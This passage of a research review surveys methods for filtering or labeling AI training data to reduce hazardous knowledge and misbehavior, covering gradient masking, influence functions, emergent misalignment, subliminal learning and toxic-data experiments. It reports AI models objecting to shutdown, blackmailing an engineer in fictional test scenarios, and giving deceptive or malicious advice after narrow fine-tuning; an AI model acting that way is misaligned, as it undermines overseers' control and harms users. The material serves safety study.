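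F1 scores are useful for comparing classifiers tested on the same labels. When Rathi and Radford compared several token classifiers and had each remove 20% of tokens, the ones with better scores made better filters. If one team reports 0.94 and another 0.89, the gap may reflect a difference in what they counted as a correct label.

### Making the labels worse on purpose

The best token classifier still disagreed with the sparse autoencoder on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, from medical to harmless or the reverse, and trained new models on the result. If r is the share of labels they flip, then

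error rate = 0.11 + 0.78r

The multiplier is less than 1 because some flips correct a wrong label. Flipping 10% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

A small increase in errors from 11% made filtering much less effective, and each further increase did less additional harm. A plausible explanation is that a model learns the most from the first medical text that gets through the filter, so more of it changes little. If so, a team with a mediocre classifier can expect little from small improvements until the classifier is close to the accurate end of the range.

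Such a team can lower the threshold instead. Rathi and Radford found that removing far more text than the classifier would at its best F1 brought models closer to the ideal of having no medical knowledge but remaining competent elsewhere, provided the models were large enough. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large model can learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains. Even so, the more text they filtered, the worse the models did on everything else.

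The labels used to train the classifier can also be wrong. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier on top of a tiny language model, had it label new text, and trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one when they used token labels, but consistently less accurate when they used document labels. They also tried giving every token the label of its sentence or document. Many of these labels were wrong, since half the tokens in a typical medical document are not medical, but the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on the autoencoder's labels.

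They do not explain why labeling tokens works better. One reason may be that harmless words mislabeled in medical documents also occur, correctly labeled, in millions of harmless sentences, so the classifier can learn that "the" and "Tuesday" carry no medical information. A wrong document label can't be offset this way, because each document has only one label.

### Training so that missed examples matter less

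Filters miss some hazardous examples, and the model then learns from them. Another group of methods is meant to control where in the network that learning happens.

For each example, training calculates a set of parameter changes called the gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks some of these changes depending on the example's label, so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

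Routing does more than filter data because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They trained a model while routing a single token, "California", to one position in its activations. Afterward, the tokens most closely tied to that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They explain that routing some examples creates features in the chosen region that are useful for a broader subject. Because those features also reduce the model's errors on related unlabeled text, training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

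When the researchers hid some labels for stories about forests and trees, their method removed more knowledge of such stories than data filtering did. It also did more damage to the model's other abilities, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea under the name Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of the network, the forget parameters, for the unwanted subject. All other parameters are retain parameters. They also sort the training data into three groups, and an example's group determines which parameters it can change:

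| Group | What the program does differently | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget: confidently labeled as unwanted | Discards the changes to the retain parameters | Forget parameters only |
| Retain: confidently labeled as harmless | Sets the forget parameters to zero while the model predicts | Retain parameters only |
| Unlabeled: everything else | Nothing | Both |

The retain group trains the network to work without the forget parameters, which the developer permanently sets to zero at the end of training. The retain group can be small. In their main experiments, Shilov and colleagues put between 75% and 90% of the harmless text in the unlabeled group, along with any unwanted text the classifier had missed.

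The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. The forget parameters learn from labeled Spanish stories and soon become good at predicting Spanish. When the model trains on an unlabeled Spanish story, every parameter can change. But the forget parameters already do most of the predicting, so they receive most of the correction, and the retain parameters learn little Spanish.

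To check this account, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels, switched off all the masks and measured how strongly new stories would change each part. Relative to the parameters' size, Spanish stories would change the forget parameters much more than English stories would, and more than they would change the retain parameters. The evidence from the retain parameters is weaker. English stories would change them only slightly more than Spanish ones, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish they seem to learn. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

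### How much leaks

Shilov and colleagues use "leakage" to measure what the model learns from missed examples. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to see how loss on Spanish depends on the amount of Spanish text. Then they trained a model with SGTM, deleted its forget parameters and measured its loss on Spanish. They used the earlier results to find how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

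In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, which came to 144 million tokens. The model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067, or about 0.7%

Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition. A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have left them all in the training data, with nothing to contain their effect. In the largest bilingual model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, so the trend with size is encouraging over the narrow range tested.

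The true leakage may be higher than 0.7%. Deleting parameters can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises its loss even if some knowledge survives. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in most of their experiments by adjusting the output probabilities after deletion, but not when measuring leakage, to keep comparisons across model sizes simple.

SGTM also makes the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, its final loss on English was about what a model trained on filtered data had reached after 80% of its training. The researchers also simulated classifiers with many combinations of missed and wrongly flagged stories. SGTM did worse than filtering on English in most of these combinations, but it removed Spanish better in all of them except where the classifier caught every Spanish story.

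### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, so Shilov and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they tried to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and trained a 254-million-parameter model. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removes biology articles, and a strict one, which also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

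The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each kind of text. High numbers are good in the biology column and bad in the others. A negative number means the model did better than an ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
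| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The difference is larger than the biology column suggests. After SGTM, the model knew about as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, compared with 4% or 5% after filtering. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because the researchers replaced the deleted articles with more training on the remaining ones. The researchers report SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

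Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the best trade-off, because its loss on biology was higher than with either filter at any given loss on the other subjects. That comparison is fair if a developer can train longer to make up for the penalty. At the training budget they used, however, the weak filter removed most of the biology and kept far more of the medicine. A hospital would probably prefer the weak filter, unlike a developer worried about the last few percent of biology.

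SGTM had no clear advantage over filtering on one important measure, how hard it is to restore the lost knowledge. Restoring the lost biology by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text after SGTM, the same as after strict filtering, and 85 million after weak filtering. When the researchers allowed for SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge, it was about as hard to undo as the weak filter. Both were far harder to undo than the unlearning method RMU, which took 13 million tokens. A second experiment, with military history and warfare as the unwanted subject, gave a similar pattern.

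These models are tiny by current standards. The largest has less than a twentieth of the parameters of O'Brien and colleagues' models. That is too few for a meaningful score on the WMDP questions, so all the results are measurements of loss. Biology also made up almost 4% of the training text, probably a much larger share than weapons-related material makes up of the web.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to 5 billion parameters. They gave each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own small module that a developer can switch off after training. With complete labels, switching off modules gave about the same result as filtering the data. In a test with 800-million-parameter models, switching off modules worked clearly better than filtering when only half of the training data was labeled. The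 filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the model with its modules switched off was as good as one 60% of the way through, and so still retained substantial capability. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the difference but acknowledge that they have not tested this directly.

### Errors with a pattern

Random label noise affects every example with the same probability. Systematic noise is concentrated in certain kinds of text. Suppose 1,000 hazardous documents cover ten techniques equally, and a classifier misses 100 of them. If the misses are random, about ten documents on each technique get through. If the classifier doesn't recognize one technique, all 100 documents on that technique get through and none on the other nine do. Recall is 90% either way, but in the second case the filter does nothing to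 stop the model from learning one of the techniques.

Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, and the missing labels in the Spanish experiment had no pattern that would make some stories harder to recognize than others. But real classifiers make systematic mistakes. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' English-only classifier might miss hazardous text in other languages much more often than its overall recall suggests.

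The difference is especially important for absorption. A missed Spanish story shares its grammar and most of its vocabulary with thousands of labeled ones, so the forget parameters can predict it easily. But a classifier might miss a forum thread about growing a pathogen because it is written in slang and looks nothing like the scientific papers in the forget set. The forget parameters may predict the thread poorly for the same reason, and then nothing keeps what the model learns from it out of the rest of the network. The leakage figure of 0.7% is therefore probably close to a best case.

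Some experiments do include patterned errors, and their results are fairly encouraging. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove virology from a model of 700 million parameters by routing only 20 tokens, among them "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to a chosen region of the model. Deleting that region at first raised the loss on ordinary web text more than on virology papers. After a little retraining on web text and two virology papers, the loss on other virology papers was still 0.18 above its original level, against 0.03 for web text. The increase on virology was still 0.17 when the 20 routed tokens were excluded, so the effect reached well beyond the labeled words.

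The errors in the Wikipedia labels also had a pattern, because many articles on medicine contain biology without counting as biology articles. The weak classifier used to train Rathi and Radford's stronger one presumably repeated the same kinds of mistakes rather than making them at random. In each of these cases, though, the mislabeled text was closely related to correctly labeled text. None of the experiments hid an entire subtopic from the labeler and then checked whether the model had learned it.

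### Accurate labels for a target that may be wrong

All these error rates measure disagreement with a label that the researchers chose. If the sparse autoencoder misses some kind of medical text, a classifier that also misses it is still scored as correct. Rathi and Radford also used the autoencoder to remove unrelated tokens from the text on which they tested the models, so the filter and this test share a definition of medicine. The exams are a more independent check, but the researchers based that definition on the exams' topics, so a filtered model could know a great deal about psychiatry and still count as a complete success.

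The Wikipedia experiment has the same limitation, because one topic classifier chose both the articles to treat as biology and the articles to test on. Roland and colleagues labeled their data by source. Their cybersecurity data includes papers from research categories such as operating systems and networking, so a model gets credit for failing to predict an ordinary paper on how computers share a connection.

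As with WMDP, an imperfect target can still be useful for comparing methods. The results show fairly convincingly that developers can make better use of imperfect labels with smaller units and routed training, but the results don't help them decide which sentences about viruses should get the label.

They may also carry over poorly to targets that are not broad subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. Medicine, Spanish and biology each have their own vocabulary, but offensive and defensive hacking share most of theirs. Casper and colleagues list filtering such closely intertwined abilities as an open problem. They also ask whether a model can acquire dangerous abilities from data that a filter has correctly judged harmless.

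Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem in their own work. Their filter worked well, but some text may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine, and a classifier trained to recognize the subject would miss it. As one alternative, they suggest filtering examples by their estimated influence on that ability.

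## Labeling examples by their effect on the model

Under one definition, an example is relevant to safety if training on it changes some measure of the model's safety. It is hazardous if it makes the model less safe and protective if it makes the model safer, even if the text has nothing to do with safety. A developer who filters by estimated influence, as Rathi and Radford suggest, therefore does not need to decide what an example is about.

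The direct way to measure an example's effect on a model is to train the model once with the example and once without it, then compare the results. Doing this for every example in a dataset of a million would take about a million extra training runs. The effect of a single example would also usually be smaller than the random differences between runs. Researchers therefore estimate effects from a model they have already trained.

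### Influence functions

Influence functions are a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million. The formula estimates how much a quantity f would change if one training example z counted for slightly more during training:

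influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the full list of the trained model's parameters.
- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the example. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how quickly that loss would rise as each parameter increased. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and z can hardly move them. Where it is nearly flat, z can move them a long way. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, makes this adjustment.
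- f is the behavior of interest, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and ∇f lists how it responds to each parameter. The raised T means that the matching entries of the two lists are multiplied and the results added up.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient on some example is (−2, −2). The training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, so the example pushes the first parameter up by 2/10 = 0.2 and the second by 2/1 = 2. Suppose also that the model's tendency to answer harmful requests rises one for one with the first parameter, and its tendency to deceive falls one for one with the second. The example's influence is then 0.2 on harmful answers and −2 on deception, which makes it slightly hazardous by the first measure and strongly protective by the second. Dividing these figures by the number of training examples predicts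 the effect of adding one copy of the example.

A full Hessian for a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. Within each layer, it describes the curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. To reduce computation further, they considered only some of each model's parameters and searched only part of the training data.

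The formula also assumes that training has found a single best set of parameters, which does not happen with large language models. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions often match the results of real retraining poorly. They interpret the estimates more narrowly, as describing how the model would change if it learned one example a little better while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. They expect the estimates to miss cases where training reorganizes what a model has learned.

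In one test, researchers looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages included a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, a story about a man close to death in a desert, and an account of living with chronic illness. A filter for text about AI might remove the spaceship scene, but it would keep the other two passages.

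Influence was also spread over many passages, and two passages with the same content could have very different effects. A passage had noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

### Choosing the behavior to measure

Every influence score depends on the choice of f. The formula requires f to change smoothly with the parameters, so f can't be a simple count of successful attacks. Researchers often use the probability of one particular answer as a proxy.

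Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Influence* how this proxy can mislead. Their fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by encouraging violence, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When they measured influence on that answer, the most influential themes in the training data included legal terms, tax relief and food. When they replaced f with the strength of a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an "evil" character, the top themes included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. On most of their datasets, the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.37 to 0.45), although the model and the training data were the same.

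Another solution is to contrast good answers with bad ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They had a model answer each test question ten times and weighted each answer by how much better or worse it was than the average for that question. Features that all ten answers share, such as being in English, then cancel out.

Both solutions still need someone to define the bad behavior. Kowal and colleagues had to decide what counts as evil, and Paulo and colleagues relied on a language model to score the answers. Effect labels are therefore subject to some of the same disagreements about harm as ordinary labels, but people only have to judge a few test answers instead of the whole training set.

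### Ranking fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that some harmless-looking examples do far more of this damage than others. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially refused every harmful request in their test. After training on 100 of the more damaging examples, it complied with about 70% of the requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples from the same dataset. Training on 100 openly harmful examples had about the same effect as the damaging harmless-looking ones.

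A content filter has nothing to detect in such data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) therefore tried filtering examples by their estimated effect on the model. They simplified the LoRIF attribution method by dropping the Hessian and computing gradients only for the last few layers of a small model. They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how similar each example's effect on the parameters would be to the effect of learning unsafe answers. The unsafe answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the labels depend on the judgments of that dataset's annotators and on GPT-4's suggestions to them.

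For comparison, the team had a language model read every example and rate its safety from 0 to 5. Each filter removed a fifth of the data. The table shows how often an automated attack succeeded after fine-tuning. The attack adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | Unfiltered data | Random removal | Language model judge | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
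| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The effect filter helped every model, but the judge made little difference to the three smaller ones. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is for Qwen, whose attack success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. For the 8B model, random removal accounts for two of the 4.7 points. The effect filter helped less against another attack, which starts with innocent questions and leads toward a harmful one over several turns. It lowered that attack's success rate by three to seven points.

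The comparison with the judge depends on how much data each filter removes. These are the results of the first attack on Llama 3.2 1B:

| Share removed | Judge | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

When each filter removes 10% of the data, the difference between them is within the margin of error. The effect filter does better at 20%, but at 40% the attack succeeds slightly more often than with unfiltered data. Removing the second 20% of the ranking made the model easier to attack, so those examples seem to have been protective on balance, even though their scores place them closer to unsafe answers than most of the dataset. The team did not include random removal in this comparison, so some of the rise could come from training on less data. Either way, a high score is not enough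 to call an example hazardous.

The filter also discarded about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 meant for safety training. That is twice its average rate. One discarded example was a short refusal to help with illegal pornography. Refusals and harmful answers often discuss the same subjects, which might make their gradients similar. These refusals may have taught the model little, or the benefit of removing other examples may have outweighed their loss. Retraining with the refusals put back would show which. The judge removed these examples at similar rates, even though it reads the text.

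Other removed examples are hard to interpret, such as an exchange in which the user writes "hi" and the assistant offers to help. Reddy and colleagues suspect that very direct answers reinforce a general habit of compliance, but they stress that the evidence is only suggestive.

### Insecure code and bad advice

An example's content and its effect on the model differ most clearly in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after fine-tuning models on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws that the user had not asked for. According to Reddy and colleagues, the resulting models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming, although no training example contained generally harmful content.

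Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced the same broad misbehavior. The second control shows that the flaws in the code were not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that slipping a flaw into someone's program suggests a malicious character, while supplying one for a lesson does not. A filter that reads only the code would give the insecure examples the same label in both cases.

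Whether insecure code counts as hazardous also depends on the safety measure. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that emergently misaligned models can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. If f were the refusal rate, the insecure code could look harmless. The model and the data mixture also matter. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal parts secure and insecure code, the model scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil". Training on only the most influential examples raised the score about tenfold.

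Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could connect the code to the later misbehavior. They collected harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned and compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of secure and insecure code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was closer to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

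Bad advice has a similar effect to insecure code. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice and then asked it 44 unrelated questions, ten times each. Before this training, more than 95% of its answers were acceptable to the language model that scored them. Afterward, about 45% were misaligned. The team then removed different fifths of the data and trained again, with 12 runs for each version:

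| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to a classifier | about 45% |
| Least harmful fifth, according to a classifier | about 47% |

WildGuard rated every example as harmful, so the team ranked the examples by the classifier's confidence. This ranking made little difference. Ranking by influence made more, even though all the examples were bad advice on the same subject. Training on the least influential examples alone still produced a misaligned model, but in the full dataset they seem to have diluted the effect of worse ones. An example's effect therefore depends partly on the other examples in the dataset.

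In another version of the experiment, half of the advice was good. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, while the influence scores made noticeably more mistakes. Filtering by influence still worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard, so, as with Rathi and Radford's document classifier, a better classification score did not lead to better filtering.

Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence, and the team could not convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

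Which examples matter also depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. For automotive advice, scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Filtering worked best with scores from the model that the team was going to train. Yet Reddy and colleagues used scores from one small Qwen model to improve Llama and Olmo models too. Their dataset mixed mathematics, code, refusals and casual conversation, and different models may rank such broad categories similarly but rank two pieces of bad career advice differently.

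### Numbers that carry a preference

In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), reading the training examples doesn't reveal their effect on the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no explicit mention of the trait. The student sometimes acquires the trait anyway, and when asked to name its favorite animal, it may enthusiastically name the cat.

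Researchers have found the effect in several OpenAI models, in Qwen2.5-7B and in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The trait passes mainly between models that share a base model, so the numbers probably don't contain a code that any reader could learn to recognize. More likely, training on them shifts parameters the two models share, so the same list may be a training example about cats for one model and meaningless for another.

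The fine-tuning method may also matter. As its title suggests, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, a developer might change an example's label by switching training methods, even with the same data and model.

When a developer trains one model on another's output, a harmful trait could spread in the same way as a fondness for cats. Inspecting the data would not rule this out. Knowing which model produced the data would help more, so labeling by source has an advantage here over labeling by content.

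### Puzzles that improved safety

Data can also improve safety without being about safety. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on trick questions from a Chinese internet forum, which they call cunning data. In one such question, the car wash is only 50 meters away, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. A model that recommends walking has overlooked that the car needs to be at the car wash. The team thought that a model that learns to look for the real purpose of a question might also notice a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request.

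The team used 72,000 such questions. During training, one copy of the model saw a hint about each trick and guided another copy that did not see the hint. For comparison, they trained models on 5,000 ordinary safety examples, half of them harmful requests and half sensitive but acceptable ones. For two collections of disguised harmful requests, the table shows the share of answers that a safety classifier rated unsafe or controversial.

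| Model | Test | Original model | Puzzles | Safety data | Puzzles, then safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | WildJailbreak | 83.0% | 72.0% | 83.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildJailbreak | 82.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 77.0% | 47.0% | 65.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Strata-Sword | 59.4% | 50.0% | 37.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Strata-Sword | 38.4% | 39.6% | 30.0% | 19.8% |
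| Qwen3-8B | Strata-Sword | 34.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 14.2% |

On WildJailbreak, the puzzles improved every model more than the safety data did, but on Strata-Sword the safety data did better for every model. A researcher who labeled the datasets by their effect would rank them differently depending on the test.

On their own, the puzzles slightly reduced the number of harmless requests that each model refused, so they did not simply make the models refuse more. But they also lowered two of the three models' scores on a programming test by five to seven points.

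The results are weaker evidence about puzzles than they appear. Wang and colleagues classified 681 of the puzzle examples as safety-related but did not retrain without them. These examples could matter even though they are less than 1% of the data, since He and colleagues changed a model's behavior drastically with only 100 examples. Wang's team also did not use the same training method on 72,000 ordinary questions, which would have separated the effect of the tricks from that of the method. Finally, they ran each setting only once. The improvement is probably real, since adding the puzzles before the safety data helped in all nine combinations of model and test, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from the tricks.

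### Examples that resemble the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios that gave them a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers compared the obvious remedy, training on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well, with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

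| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Bad behavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

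The large set of test-like scenarios and the small set of advice were equally protective on the test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. The researchers consider the test-like data risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

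If f is a single test, influence scores will be high for whatever improves performance on that test, and the examples most like the test may score highest. A developer who used these scores to choose protective data could easily select the less useful dataset. More varied tests reduce the problem, though they can't cover every situation a model will encounter.

The advice data also shows that an example's topic reveals little about its effect. As the last step in producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of bad behavior was 19%, almost as high as with no added data. A classifier would probably label both versions as good advice about ethical dilemmas.

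Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in such a plot. That fits with Grosse and colleagues' finding that the spaceship scene influenced a model's objection to being shut down, but neither result proves that science fiction causes misbehavior in general.

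These experiments measured the effect of whole datasets by training on them, which avoids the approximations in influence functions but does not show which individual examples caused the effect.

### Cost, noise and timing

A large developer can afford to label hundreds of millions of documents by their effect on the model, at least with a small scoring model, but the time required depends on the method. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to compute ordinary influence scores for 1,000 examples, not counting inverting the Hessian. At that rate, scoring O'Brien and colleagues' 410 million web documents would take about 15 years on the same hardware. A much faster method, which only checks how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction, took 57 seconds for the 1,000 examples and would need about nine months for the web documents. Reddy and colleagues scored all of Tulu 3 in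 about an hour on eight specialized chips, which could score 410 million examples of similar length in less than three weeks.

The methods that need less compute are less reliable. Kowal and colleagues' quick check did best on a real fine-tuning dataset in which 2–3% of the examples were toxic. A model trained on the safest 5% of that data followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which also caused broader misbehavior, the quick check sometimes failed completely. It works when the harmful examples resemble the behavior they cause. Rathi and Radford's token classifier, which also approximates influence with less compute, has the same weakness.

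The noise in influence estimates is harder to dismiss. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The paper attributes this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and, more basically, the fact that a change in a model's parameters does not always produce a matching change in its behavior. Better computers would help only with the Hessian approximation.

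The best way to answer this objection is to retrain a model and check whether the labels were right. Paulo and colleagues divided their bad advice into tenths by estimated influence and trained a separate model on each. The least influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points lower than random examples did, and the most influential tenth a rate about 20 points higher. The rates in between mostly followed the ranking. This is good evidence that the scores can sort large groups of examples, but it does not show that the score of any one example is accurate. A developer could therefore reasonably use such scores to filter a dataset, but should hesitate to attribute a model's behavior to a particular document.

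The timing objection is only partly right. Paulo and colleagues computed their scores from models that had already become misaligned, which is too late to prevent the first failure. But Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3 with an existing small model before fine-tuning the others, and Kowal and colleagues' quick check needs only the model from before fine-tuning.

Even so, a developer can score data in advance only for behavior that someone has thought to measure. Before 2025, a team screening programming examples would have had little reason to ask how they affected a model's advice about marriage or money. After training, developers can catch some of these unexpected effects with broad tests that they didn't use to choose the data. An audit of this kind exposed the weakness of Anthropic's test-like scenarios.

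## Dangerous knowledge and harmful dispositions

When O'Brien and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data, their models knew less about the subject and were slow to relearn it. Other teams have removed toxic text, such as insults, threats and hate speech, and some of their filtered models were harder to make safe than unfiltered ones. One possible reason is that a virology paper mostly adds to what a model knows, while abusive text may also shape its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do.

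### Adding toxic text on purpose

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on versions of C4, a web corpus, with different amounts of toxic text removed. Models trained on more heavily filtered data generated less toxic text but were worse at recognizing toxicity after fine-tuning. The models that recognized it best were trained on data passed through an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

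In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that recognizes toxicity better is also easier to correct. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, with the posts making up at most 25% of the data. They then tried to make the models less toxic with several methods, including activation steering and DPO. Activation steering finds the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it while the model writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

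The table compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on data that was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the treatment did more damage to the model's general language ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
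| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model starts out more toxic than the clean model but ends up less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering lowers its toxicity score to 2.6 but damages its language considerably. A fairer comparison is therefore between weak steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, where the 4chan model still has a lower toxicity score (16.3 against 19.8) and much less damage. Beyond 10% 4chan data, steering becomes less effective again, though it still works better than on the clean model.

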